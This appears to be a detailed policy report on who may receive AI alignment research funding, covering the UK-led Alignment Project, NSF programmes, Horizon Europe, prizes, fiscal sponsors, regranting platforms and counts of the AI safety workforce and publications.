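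### How a coalition reaches further than its members

The Alignment Project is a coalition of governments, companies, philanthropies and investors. Applicants fill in one form, and UK AISI runs the first checks and the review. Each funder may then score proposals by its own criteria and issue its own funding agreement, so one call can reach people whom some of the funders cannot pay.

| Member | What it brings | Main limit |
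|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Grants, and advice from its own researchers | Subsidy law restricts grants to companies |
| Canadian government, through the research institute CIFAR | Up to C$1 million | Canadian research only |
| Schmidt Sciences | Grants | Its own calls require a charity or equivalent |
| Venture investors, such as the Safe AI Fund | Equity investment | The company must be worth owning |
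| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits | Credits can't pay salaries |
| OpenAI | £5.6 million | None announced on who may receive it |

Canada is the clearest example. It gave its share specifically to support Canadian research (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). A Canadian minister can defend that to voters, and Canadian professors gain access to an international competition. CIFAR chose to support four projects with C$165,000 each for one year and a possible second (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). All four leaders work at the University of Toronto or the University of Alberta. The first year costs C$660,000, so the $1M pledge could not pay for a second year of all four.

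OpenAI's money, by contrast, paid for more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed for UK AISI. OpenAI did not have to write a call, check applicants or recruit reviewers, although Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that helps donors fund science, helped administer the grant. A donor with few grantmaking staff can fund a lot of alignment research this way. The coalition's funding grew from £15 million at its launch to £27 million by February 2026, and OpenAI provided nearly half of the increase.

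A coalition doesn't remove its members' restrictions, though. An applicant still has to meet the criteria of at least one member that has money left, and the members describe the project differently. Schmidt Sciences presented its grants as support for academic researchers, with venture capital for commercial work, which leaves little room for the independent teams mentioned on UK AISI's website. The two engineers in Manchester could apply to the whole coalition without any member being able to fund them.

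### The missing second round

The strongest objection to this praise is that the Alignment Project has run only one funding round. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published in February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced the projects it had chosen and promised to open the next round that summer. The UK government made the same promise in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

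By mid-August, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had changed its mind. It wrote on the home page of *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to run further academic grant programmes. It gave no reason there. There were therefore no second-round terms to compare with the first round's, and a researcher who had spent the spring preparing an application could not submit it.

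Officials often use the word "academic" loosely, so it may not mean much. But if UK AISI limits its next programmes to universities, it will have dropped the most open part of its experiment with eligibility. Companies and new nonprofits can't assume that the 2025 definitions still apply.

Philanthropies also cancel programmes, as Coefficient did with its Forecasting Fund. Public programmes face an added risk because ministers like to announce new schemes and nobody gets much credit for the second round of an old one. Regular deadlines would help outsiders more than insiders, since a professor still draws a salary while she waits a year for the next call, but an independent researcher has to find other work.

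### Other British and Canadian programmes

UK AISI had two earlier grant programmes, and the differences show how much freedom one agency has over its own rules.

UK AISI's first grant programme was the Systemic Safety Grants, for research on how AI could harm wider systems such as finance or healthcare. *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme* (2024) describes small initial grants with expert support and, where needed, computing. Granted AI, a commercial grants directory, lists the main applicants as UK-based researchers, with foreign collaborators welcome. Applications closed in November 2024, and UK AISI chose 20 projects.

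The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, dropped the domestic limit. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists awards of £50,000 to £200,000 for researchers at British or foreign universities and nonprofits, for work on topics such as cyber-attacks and misuse. The fund excluded companies and paid monthly in arrears. A few months later, the Alignment Project added companies and raised the usual maximum to £1 million. In under a year, the agency had gone from a mostly domestic programme to one open to applicants worldwide, apparently without needing a new law. In Britain at least, officials had a good deal of discretion over eligibility, although defenders of stricter rules sometimes describe them as unavoidable.

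ARIA is more open on legal form but less open on location. Its calls have welcomed individuals as well as universities, charities and companies, which is rare for a public funder. Under programmes such as Safeguarded AI, which aims for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do, it normally wants most of the work to take place in Britain, but it makes exceptions for foreign projects that it expects to benefit the country. Parliament designed ARIA to take this kind of risk, and the 2022 act that created it lets it give particular weight to the possible benefits of research with a high chance of failure and frees it from ordinary procurement rules. UK AISI sits inside a government department and has no such act, so copying ARIA's rules would be harder for it than ARIA's example suggests.

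In Canada, CIFAR takes part in an open international call, but its own calls remain narrow. For its *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), which offered up to C$70,000 a year for two years, each principal investigator had to belong to the faculty of a Canadian university, and the main one had to be an expert in the social sciences or humanities. A Canadian nonprofit that studies how governments should regulate AI could not lead a project, even though the subject suited its work. Requiring a faculty post seems inconsistent with CIFAR's own review criteria, which gave 35% of the weight to potential social impact and only 15% to the applicants' record of excellent research.

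| Programme | Who can receive money | Location | Size of grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, 2025 | Universities, nonprofits, companies | Any country | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Challenge Fund | Universities, research bodies, nonprofits | Any country | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Systemic Safety Grants | Research organisations | Britain, with foreign collaborators | Small initial grants |
| ARIA | Individuals and most organisations | Mainly Britain | Varies by call |
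| CIFAR Catalyst Projects, 2025 call | University faculty | Canada | Up to C$140,000 over two years |

### Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, has a budget of more than €90 billion for 2021 to 2027. Its rules look daunting to a small group, because a typical collaborative project needs at least three independent organisations from three countries. At least one of those countries must be an EU member, and the others must be either members or "associated" with the programme, which generally means that they pay into it. Britain has been associated since 2024, and Canada joined the same year for the part of the programme that funds most collaborative research. An American university can usually join a project but must fund its own work, unless the call makes an exception or its contribution is essential.

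The requirement to have three partners in three countries is hard to meet for someone with an idea and no contacts, while professors who already know each other can meet it with a few emails. It makes sense for an EU programme, which exists partly to get researchers in different countries to work together, but it has little to do with whether applicants can account for the money.

Horizon Europe has a better route for small applicants. Some projects may pass money on to "third parties", including individuals, normally up to €60,000 each. The consortium runs its own open call, checks the applicants and is accountable to the European Commission for the total. NLnet, a Dutch foundation, has used such funding to give hundreds of small grants for free software and open internet technology, many of them to people working alone. It pays grantees when they complete agreed milestones.

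Giving small grants through a charity may be the most useful model for AI safety in any public programme. A charity that already deals with independent researchers could run the grants, and the government would have to audit only the charity. This resembles the philanthropic regranting that now pays many independent researchers, except that a public body sets the conditions. The main drawbacks are that the charity needs staff and that its contacts may influence who hears about the money.

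Horizon Europe also eases cash flow by normally paying an advance at the start of a project and further instalments after periodic reports. It holds back part of each grant, usually 5%, as a contribution to a common insurance fund. If one participant fails and can't repay what it owes, the fund covers the loss, and the others get their contributions back at the end. A national agency could do the same for new nonprofits, which would find it much easier to go without 5% of a £240,000 grant, or £12,000, for a year than £40,000.

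### Prizes and bounties

A prize pays whoever achieves a stated result, and a bounty pays a set amount for each useful contribution. Neither requires the government to trust the recipient in advance, so officials can let almost anyone take part.

Since 2010, US law has let any federal agency run prize competitions and pay the winners directly, including individuals. An individual winner must be a US citizen or permanent resident, and a company must have its main place of business in the country. An unaffiliated researcher who meets the citizenship or residency rule can therefore win federal money without the university she would be told to find before applying for a grant, because the agency can see her result before it pays.

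Some AI safety problems suit bounties and open competitions. UK AISI opened a bounty programme in late 2024 for new tests of dangerous abilities in AI agents. In 2025 it also helped to sponsor a competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, which invited people to trick AI agents into breaking their rules. Nearly 2,000 people took part and made about 1.8 million attempts, for around $170,000 in prizes. A grant programme probably couldn't have recruited so many testers for that much money. Many of them would have had no chance of a research grant, but their credentials didn't matter because each attempt could be judged by whether the agent broke its rules.

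Prizes and bounties are a good way to pay strangers for testing, but they are much worse at supporting people and bringing new researchers into the field. Someone who needs a salary to study deception in AI models for a year can't live on the chance of winning, so entrants with savings or an employer have a large advantage. Much alignment research also has no result that a judge could check. For example, an argument that a whole approach is misguided may take years to evaluate.

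### NSF's Tech Labs

The most ambitious American proposal came from NSF, which in December 2025 announced Tech Labs, a plan to fund teams of full-time researchers in independent organisations outside universities. NSF suggested $10 million to $50 million a year for each team, with payments tied to milestones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had been promoting a similar idea under the name X-Labs. It argued that some research needs stable teams with their own engineers, and that grants to individual professors rarely produce such teams.

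The December notice invited comments, due in January 2026, not applications. It is unclear how far NSF has taken the plan since then, and AI safety groups should not budget for it.

Even if NSF carries it out in full, Tech Labs would be open only to large organisations. The lower figure of $10 million a year is about 37 times what NSF offered annually under the smaller Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants. An established nonprofit with dozens of researchers might qualify, but the four founders in California would not. The plan is still useful to reformers, because in proposing it NSF concedes that universities are not the only places where the government can responsibly pay for research. For some of its technology programmes, NSF can use flexible agreements called "other transactions", which are not grants and need not follow the Uniform Guidance. If NSF can write such an agreement for a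 $50 million laboratory, it should be able to design a much simpler one for $100,000.

### Objections and replies

Taxpayers might reasonably ask why British money should pay for research in California, and ministers have mostly answered by pointing to gains at home. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in February 2026 that people have to trust AI before the country can benefit from it, and that alignment research addresses this directly. UK AISI also benefits from the research it funds, because recipients own any intellectual property they produce but give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence to use it. A British agency could therefore use a test for deceptive models that its grantee built at Stanford.

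The strongest version of the objection, which this doesn't answer, is that Britain could let someone else pay, since British agencies could read public research anyway. But if other governments reason the same way, nobody pays. A coalition helps because each government can see that the others are contributing. Canada and Australia have joined Britain, and Canada's condition that its money stay in Canada seems reasonable to accept in return for its membership. The coalition would be a much better answer if the United States had joined too.

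Some research topics pose greater security risks than others. A proof about how AI systems learn carries little risk, and the researcher will normally publish it. A better way to get past a model's safeguards could help an attacker, and the Challenge Fund invited foreign researchers to work on misuse and cyber-attacks. Checks on finances and registration won't reveal whether someone plans to share sensitive results with a hostile government. The University of Lethbridge's *NSERC-CSE Research Communities Grants* describes Canadian grants for unclassified research on safe AI, under which some members of each team must also do classified research in Ottawa with CSE, Canada's signals intelligence agency. That programme can't reasonably be open to unknown applicants from abroad. But it makes more sense to attach security conditions to the projects that need them than to exclude foreigners from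 everything. UK AISI does something similar with publication, deciding on restrictions case by case.

Of the objections to opening programmes to more applicants, payment in arrears best answers the risk of fraud, because a fake nonprofit would have to do months of convincing work with its own money before it received anything. But it does this by moving the risk to grantees, including honest newcomers. Advances would move a little of that risk back to the funder. Even if one new nonprofit in twenty vanished with a £40,000 advance on a £240,000 grant, UK AISI would lose less than 1% of the grant money, and due diligence should keep the real rate lower.

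The cost of checking small grantees is a better argument for keeping some limits, and a good reason for the Alignment Project's usual £50,000 minimum. But someone who needs $40,000 for a year's living costs falls below that minimum, even if she finds a host. Governments could lower the cost by checking faster. The UK science ministry aims to assess initial applications to a different scheme, the *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*, and finish its due diligence screening within three working days. That is only a target, and checking a new foreign charity would presumably take longer. For very small grants, having an intermediary do the checks still looks cheaper than speeding them up.

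Opening a programme also brings in more applications that fail. UK AISI received over 800 in the first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and funded 60. It limited the wasted effort by using a short initial form, whose main parts had limits of 500, 500 and 200 words. Only the 101 shortlisted applicants had to write a full proposal, with help from a UK AISI adviser. If the initial form took 15 hours and the full proposal 80 (both guesses), applicants spent about 335 hours per grant awarded. At NSF, whose eligibility rules are much narrower, the figure is about 620.

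## Whether the rules keep able applicants out

A researcher whom a programme won't pay directly may still get the money through an intermediary. Defenders of the usual public rules rely on this, while opponents reply that every intermediary adds delay or expense, or gains a say over the work. Each side could be right about different researchers, depending on which of four main routes they can use.

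### Pairing with a host organisation

The Alignment Project offered to find host organisations for independent researchers. A researcher could submit the short first-stage form before any organisation had approved it. If her proposal did well, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) could match her with a host, which would sign the funding agreement, claim the money each month and pay her. UK AISI would not negotiate the agreement's terms with the researcher or the host.

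It isn't clear how this fits with the rule that the lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host. Presumably the host would employ the researcher for the length of the project, or one of its staff would be the nominal lead while she worked as a contractor. The budget rules allow the second arrangement, since they count contractors on the project team as staff costs.

The researcher pays nothing for the host's help. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lets the host claim 20% of labour costs as overhead without further paperwork, or a different figure if it can justify one. If a $200,000 project includes $150,000 of pay, the host can claim another $30,000 for overhead. A researcher who founds her own organisation instead has to pay for registration, legal advice and the new bank account herself, because UK AISI doesn't cover the costs of setting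 up a new entity.

The host may not think $30,000 is enough to take on a stranger. It has to pay her before UK AISI reimburses it, keep a full audit trail of her time, and accept responsibility for her as a collaborator. If she abandons the project without a good reason, the funders may ask for part of the money back, and the host is the one that signed the agreement. An organisation that has only read her application has good reason to hesitate, though one that already knows her work might happily accept these terms.

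UK AISI told applicants in one answer that independent researchers would "usually be paired" with an organisation, but in another only that they might be, case by case. Its announcement of the 60 successful projects didn't mention how many pairings it had arranged, so outsiders can't tell whether this route worked.

### Working under a university's grant

A researcher can also work on someone else's grant. Suppose a professor wants an independent researcher to build deception tests for an NSF project. The professor's university signs the agreement with NSF and is responsible for all of the money. It can hire the researcher as a consultant and pay her invoices or, if she has an organisation, sign a subaward, which passes on part of the grant and the federal conditions attached to it. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme allowed both and required each proposal to name every consultant,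 collaborator and subawardee.

A large consultant's fee takes more of the budget than a subaward of the same size. A university normally charges its full indirect rate on the whole fee, but only on the first part of a subaward, which was $25,000 when the programme ran and has been $50,000 since October 2024. At a rate of 55%, paying a consultant $150,000 adds $82,500 in indirect costs. A subaward of the same size would have added $13,750 under the old limit and would add $27,500 now. NSF covers these costs, but they come out of a capped award, so the professor has a reason to prefer a partner with an organisation, such as the four founders in California, over someone working alone.

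This route suits a researcher with a skill that a professor already wants. It is much worse for someone with her own idea, because the professor would have to adopt the idea and use the one proposal he could join at that deadline on it. She also had to guess which professor would win, because the one-proposal limit also applied to consultants.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) must also approve money for a foreign partner. Its *Proposed Changes to the Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide* specifies that this covers individuals as well as organisations, and consultancies as well as subawards, so a university needs approval even to hire a researcher in Bengaluru as a consultant.

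### Fiscal sponsorship

Philanthropic money more often passes through a fiscal sponsor. The researcher approaches a charity whose purposes fit her work, and if the charity approves the project, the two sign an agreement. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025), the agreement sets out their responsibilities, reporting and terms. Donors then give to the charity, which holds the money, pays the bills and handles legal compliance.

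The sponsoring charity has to keep real control of the money, because a donor's tax deduction would be doubtful if the charity merely forwarded the gift to a person the donor chose. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, the sponsor must be free to spend the money itself or grant it to someone else. It ordinarily pays the project as long as the project keeps to the agreement, but the researcher has no absolute right to money she raised.

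The two most common forms of sponsorship give the sponsor different degrees of this control. In Model A, the project becomes part of the sponsor. According to *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, the sponsor employs or contracts the project's staff, sponsors their work visas if needed, and has the final say over the project's assets and debts. In Model C, the project remains a separate body and the sponsor makes grants to it. OpenGrants' *Fiscal Sponsorship for Grant Seekers* puts the average fee at 12% of a project's revenue for Model A and 7% for Model C.

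At least two US charities offer sponsorship specifically for AI safety. Ashgro typically charges between 5% and 10% of a project's revenue. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* gives a fee of about 7% of what the project spends. A fee on revenue costs slightly more than the same percentage of spending, because the sponsor also takes its percentage of the money that pays the fee. To put $200,000 into research, a funder would have to give the following:

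| Sponsor | Fee | Funder must give | Amount of the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro, lowest usual rate | 5% of revenue | $210,500 | $10,500 |
| Convergence Analysis | 7% of spending | $214,000 | $14,000 |
| Average, Model C | 7% of revenue | $215,100 | $15,100 |
| Ashgro, highest usual rate | 10% of revenue | $222,200 | $22,200 |
| Average, Model A | 12% of revenue | $227,300 | $27,300 |

All of these are far below a university's rate, although a university also provides an office and colleagues. Opponents of the public rules therefore have a weak case when they complain about the money an intermediary takes, and a better one when they complain about access and independence.

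Convergence Analysis wants projects that will spend at least $100,000 a year and start within six months, so a researcher who needs only $40,000 to live on for a year has too small a budget. It says that when it refuses a project, the reason is often a lack of capacity. It also looks for strong funding prospects, which can create a circular problem. A funder such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund wants an individual to have a sponsor first, while a sponsor may not want her until a funder is interested. A sponsor can solve this by agreeing to host her if the money arrives. Convergence does promise an answer within two weeks of the first call.

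Losing some independence matters more to an organisation than to one person. The guide on the Effective Altruism Forum warns that sponsorship can slow decisions and restrict how a project hires, travels and manages its money. Someone who works alone may find these limits tedious, but they probably won't change her research, whereas a team of eight that wants to hire quickly will have to deal with them every week.

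Sponsors can also handle government money. The *Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023* (2023), by Social Impact Commons and the National Network of Fiscal Sponsors, found that the sponsors surveyed managed about $2.6 billion for 12,184 projects, including $576 million (22%) from governments. The average was about $214,000 per project, so a $200,000 safety project would be close to the average size. Fees are higher for government-funded projects, though, and these projects can require sponsors to meet higher audit standards. According to the Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Directory facts*, thirty sponsors charge 12% or more for them.

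But a government funder may not accept sponsors at all. The National Endowment for the Arts' *Fiscal Sponsorship* bars ineligible groups and individuals from having an eligible organisation apply on their behalf. NSF has its own rules, and under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems the result might have depended on the sponsor. Convergence Analysis does its own research, so it could plausibly have applied as a US research nonprofit and employed an independent researcher to lead the project. A charity that mainly does administration for others would have had more trouble qualifying as a research nonprofit. These judgements are based on the programme's wording, which NSF might have interpreted differently.

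### Regranting platforms

The platform Manifund combines sponsorship with a source of money. It gives AI safety experts, whom it calls regrantors, budgets to award as they see fit. An applicant posts a public proposal, sometimes at a regrantor's invitation. If a regrantor decides to fund it, Manifund checks that it can legally pay, gets the grant agreement signed and sends the money. Manifund is a US charity, so the donor can take a tax deduction even though the researcher has no charitable status. Manifund says in *Ways to give* that it takes 5% of donations and gives donors no veto over what the regrantors fund.

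Manifund is probably the easiest of the four routes for a small sum, because the researcher doesn't need to find a sponsor and Manifund aims to process grants within days. It can also fund companies. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* describes how Jueyan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, used it to invest $400,000 in one company and lend $400,000 to another.

Manifund's main limit is the size of its grants. Its *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,400. In the cycle from April 2025 to June 2026, only one project, the established research group Forethought, received $200,000 or more from regrantors. Five regrantors gave it a total of $365,000, and the largest share came from Neel Nanda, who wrote that he had asked Forethought to apply.

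Small grants can still lead to larger ones. Neuronpedia, a tool for studying the insides of AI models, began on Manifund with a $2,500 proposal and now has users at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Gavin Leech's 2024 review of AI safety research started with $8,000 from one regrantor, and Coefficient Giving then paid for the rest. Manifund picked these examples to attract donors, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. But they show that a researcher with no track record can use a small grant to build one for a larger funder to judge.

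### The same project, five applicants

Suppose five applicants propose the same project, a set of tests for deception in AI models. The research would cost $200,000, including about $150,000 for pay. The table compares what each applicant could have received from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the Alignment Project and Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical call while those programs were open. An asterisk marks an inference from the published terms. The other entries follow directly from what the funders wrote.

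| Applicant | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Alignment Project | Open Philanthropy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US professor | Yes, through the university. NSF pays about $110,000 in indirect costs at a 55% rate | Yes, through the university. The fund pays about $30,000 in overheads | Yes, through the university. The funder pays at most $20,000 in indirect costs and the university bears the rest |
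| UK doctoral student | Not as applicant. Perhaps as a consultant to a US university that can justify hiring abroad* | Through her university, with an employee as lead. The fund pays about $30,000 in overheads | Yes. If the money goes through her university, up to $20,000 more* |
| US independent researcher | Not as applicant. As a university's consultant, or as an employee of a research nonprofit that applies* | Usually through a host, which claims about $30,000 | Yes, directly, or through a fiscal sponsor for about $10,500 to $27,300* |
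| Six-month-old nonprofit in India | Not as applicant. Perhaps a subaward from a US university, with NSF's approval and India's* | Eligible, but must pass financial checks, spend before it is paid and get India's permission* | Eligible, with a higher bar, extra legal checks and India's permission* |
| UK start-up | Not as applicant. Perhaps a subaward from a US university that can justify it* | Yes, probably as investment in return for shares. A grant only below the subsidy ceiling | Unclear. The call listed no type of grant for companies* |

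Safe Learning-Enabled Systems would have turned away four of the five as applicants, and none of the four could be sure of getting its money another way. A consultant or subawardee gets part of a project that someone else leads, so the person who thought of the tests would have had to give them to a professor. The Alignment Project poses a milder version of the same problem for the doctoral student. She could do all the work, but the grant would be recorded as her supervisor's, which matters when she applies for her first job.

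Two of the three funders would have considered the US independent researcher, and neither route would have taken much from her research budget. That is a much better result than critics of the public rules might expect. She differs from the professor mostly in how many people have to agree. The professor needs the funder and her own university, which has an office for this, while the independent researcher needs a funder and then a host or sponsor that has never heard of her, unless the funder pays her directly.

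The Indian nonprofit is in the worst position of the five, and no change to American or British eligibility rules would fix it. It is too new to register for foreign donations, so it would need the Indian government's permission for this particular grant. A foreign fiscal sponsor wouldn't remove the problem, because the money would still have to enter India. The sponsor might instead hire the founders as contractors, since Indian law generally treats payment for commercial services differently from a donation. The founders would need a lawyer to confirm that, and their nonprofit would still have no money of its own.

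All three calls had closed by the end of 2025, so even applicants who do well in the table would have had to find another programme in 2026.

### Direct evidence of exclusion

There is very little direct evidence, and most of it comes from funders and intermediaries with a stake in the answer. A count of applications rejected as ineligible would be the most useful start. The UK AI Security Institute must have one, because it screened every application for eligibility before anyone judged its quality. It rejected about 700 applications at the first stage, but its announcement didn't separate those that failed the eligibility screen from those with weak ideas. Defenders of the rules would be nearly right about this programme if 20 of those applications were ineligible, but badly wrong if 300 were.

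Even that count would miss anyone who found a host before applying. The large number of institutions behind the applications suggests that most applicants already had a host, but it doesn't show whether independent researchers found hosts easily or mostly didn't apply.

There also doesn't seem to be a public survey asking independent AI safety researchers whether eligibility rules have stopped them from applying. The nearest thing is a survey of fiscal sponsors across the American nonprofit sector. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Is on the Rise* reports that 71% of respondents saw demand for their services increase. This figure could support either side, because rising demand means that many people can't receive money directly, but also that many of them have found someone who can receive it for them. The survey covers arts groups and neighbourhood charities, so it may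 not apply to AI safety.

Hosts publish accounts by people they have sponsored, so these are easy to find. In Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, the coordinator of AI Safety Info, a website that answers questions about AI safety, says Ashgro made the project possible by keeping bureaucracy away from it and working out how to pay a team spread around the world. Convergence Analysis lists Modeling Cooperation and Technologies for Pandemic Defense among its sponsored projects. These examples are good evidence that competent people use this route, but they don't show how many others asked and were turned down.

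People who failed to find a host have little reason to write about it, and those who left the field may no longer be thinking about AI safety grants. Manifold Markets' *Legal notes international payments fiscal sponsorship* does offer a view from a potential sponsor's side. These are informal, undated staff notes from the prediction-market company that Manifund grew out of, and they discuss what would happen if Manifund sponsored the Long-Term Future Fund. The writer worried that Manifund's bookkeeping was too loose for this. The writer thought a young charity could accept occasional mistakes in its own affairs, but should meet a higher standard when it sold the service of taking legal responsibility for others.

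Those worries are old, and Manifund has handled many grants since, but they suggest a shortage of willing hosts may matter more than fees. A good sponsor should be somewhat reluctant, and Convergence Analysis's limit on numbers is another sign that hosts may be scarce. If so, the defenders' claim that a capable researcher can generally join an institution is true only while there are enough careful hosts, and nobody has counted how many would-be grantees those hosts turn away. Sponsors could publish that number most easily, since they already hold a call with each applicant.

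### Measuring the people who never applied

Funders' files don't cover people who never applied, so an evaluator would need a list of potential applicants compiled independently of the applications received. Training programmes such as MATS and BlueDot have such lists, as do conference and workshop organisers. The evaluator would ask everyone on the list whether they had considered a particular call, whether they had read its conditions and, if they didn't apply, why not. The best time to ask would be within a few weeks of the deadline, before people settle on an explanation that makes them look good.

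She would then have to find out whether the people who stopped were able, without relying on their own opinion. She could ask them for a 300-word outline, mix these with outlines from real applicants, and have experienced reviewers score them all without knowing which were which. Some people would write a careless outline for free, so she would need to pay for their time or offer a small prize.

Finally, she would follow them for a year or so. Some would have found a host, another funder or a job in the same line of work, so the rules would only have delayed them. An invented example shows how quickly the numbers can shrink. Of 400 people on a list, 120 have no host, and 50 of those looked at the call and gave up because of its conditions. Reviewers think 10 of the 50 outlines are good enough to fund, and 7 of those 10 people find other support within six months. The rules have then kept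 out 3 able people, compared with 60 funded by a programme like the Alignment Project. If only 1 of the 10 had found other support, the rules would have kept out 9, a serious loss for one call in a small field. The real figures could be much higher or lower.

With a fixed budget, a funder that accepted the 3 extra people would have had to reject 3 of those it funded. The field therefore loses only the difference in value between the best excluded projects and the weakest funded ones. That difference could be tiny, or it could be very large if the best ideas come from unusual places, as supporters of open funding believe. The blind scores would give some idea of which is true, though reviewers may underrate ideas that don't look like normal academic work.

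A funder could do part of this on its own. UK AISI checked eligibility before quality. It could read a random 100 of the ineligible applications, which would take about 33 hours at 20 minutes each, and estimate how many good proposals its rules had excluded. This would miss people who read the conditions and didn't apply. An evaluator who started from training programmes would miss people too, since anyone who got into MATS has already met mentors who might host them. The rules are most likely to keep out the people with the fewest contacts, who are also the hardest to count.

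## Whether the rules explain who works in the field

The people who entered AI safety are easier to count than the people the rules kept out, but the counts are still rough. The most detailed public headcount, from September 2025, is based on web searches for organisations focused on AI safety and estimates of their full-time staff from their websites. It found about 1,100 people, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy.

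The table sorts the technical organisations by type. It leaves out three that had closed and one duplicate entry, and it groups small teams whose legal form is unclear with the nonprofits.

| Type | Organisations | Full-time staff | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and small groups | 31 | 263 | 43% |
| Companies | 15 | 163 | 27% |
| University groups | 17 | 136 | 22% |
| Government bodies | 2 | 51 | 8% |
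| People working alone | 1 | 1 | Under 1% |

Nonprofits have the largest share of the headcount, and most of them rely on philanthropic money. This doesn't establish that philanthropic rules built the field, because the headcount starts from organisations known for AI safety, which favours nonprofits. It leaves out a professor whose students study deception in AI models unless her group already has a reputation for safety work. It may also undercount the university groups it includes. It lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, though a researcher there put the number at about 18. Chinese groups are mostly absent, as are people working alone, many of whom have been paid by the Long-Term Future Fund.

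MATS paid a contractor to compile a newer map of the field in spring 2026, and *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) describes some of the difficulties. One man held a senior position at four organisations, so adding up their staff lists would count him four times. Contractors, including the one who compiled the map, may not appear anywhere. Some programmes for young researchers cover several causes and spend perhaps 10–25% of their effort on AI, which makes it unclear how many of their staff to include. Many other organisations turned out to be abandoned websites.

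Counting papers gives almost the opposite picture. A language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted in 2026 at ICLR and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and classified 999 as AI safety papers. That is 8.3% of the total, compared with 0.3% at those two conferences and NeurIPS in 2019. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers more venues, found that the number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they made up 6.4% of accepted papers.

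About 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 with available full text had a link to a known AI safety organisation or funder, compared with five of nine in 2019. The search misses perhaps one link in ten, but most people who write safety papers evidently work outside the organisations in the table. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy more often than any other philanthropy. It appears in 120 of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, while the Long-Term Future Fund appears in 10.

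Universities also produce more of this research than companies do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) attributes 438 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 to universities and 255 to companies, after dividing credit for joint papers. The comparison covers selected leading institutions and has no category for nonprofits.

The best figures by country come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *AI safety* covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. Of these, 21% had an author from an American organisation, 12% from a Chinese one, 5% from a German one, and 4% each from British and Indian ones. Carnegie Mellon University had the most articles (646), followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing (588). ETO warns that its data omit unpublished research by companies and armed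 forces. The total also includes articles with no stated affiliation, so every country's share looks a little smaller than it is.

These percentages imply a total of about 56,000 articles. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used 216 keywords and a language model to sort papers from a chosen set of venues, and found 2,874 that were purely about safety. The counts differ partly because of the choice of venues and partly because of the definition of safety. ETO's *How we define AI safety* explains that the observatory had to write its own definition because the field has no widely accepted one.

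The counts therefore describe two overlapping groups. One is a core of perhaps one or two thousand people in dedicated organisations, many of which depend on philanthropy. The other is a much larger number of academics and company researchers who publish on safety, often alongside other subjects. Most people in the larger group seem to do this work without AI safety money, so the eligibility rules for that money can't explain much about who is in it. The rules may help explain who is in the core.

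### Who received the money

The first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems has the clearest list of recipients. In late 2023, NSF announced 11 projects totaling $10.9 million.

| Institutions | Subject |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detecting data unlike what a system learned from |
| Princeton | Monitoring self-driving cars and home robots, and stepping in |
| Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Power systems during rare events |
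| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Safety guarantees for systems that learn by trial and error |
| Pennsylvania | Safety guarantees for robots that learn by trial and error |
| Harvard | Mathematical assurances for generative AI |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Autonomous systems that adapt to unexpected obstacles |
| Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Monitoring systems in unfamiliar environments |
| Virginia | Stress tests for self-driving software |
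| Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta University Research Institute | Assessing the safety of autonomous systems |
| UCLA, Illinois | Safety constraints on what generative AI produces |

All the money went to universities, if Augusta's research institute counts as part of its university. Of the 15 institutions, which are in 13 states, 12 are public. Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, three of the biggest names in American AI research, are not on the list. Both of the University of Pennsylvania's projects involve members of its robotics laboratory (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*).

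If NSF spent all the money it had planned for the programme, about $9 million remained for the second round. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* describes a project that was not among the first 11, so NSF made at least one later award. The project's title labels it collaborative research, which at NSF normally means that several institutions share the work. This one award is not enough to show whether the second round went to different kinds of recipient.

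The Alignment Project's first round was about three times as large, and its average grant was roughly £450,000, calculated from the UK AI Security Institute's totals. The winners came from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*, and the applications from 42.

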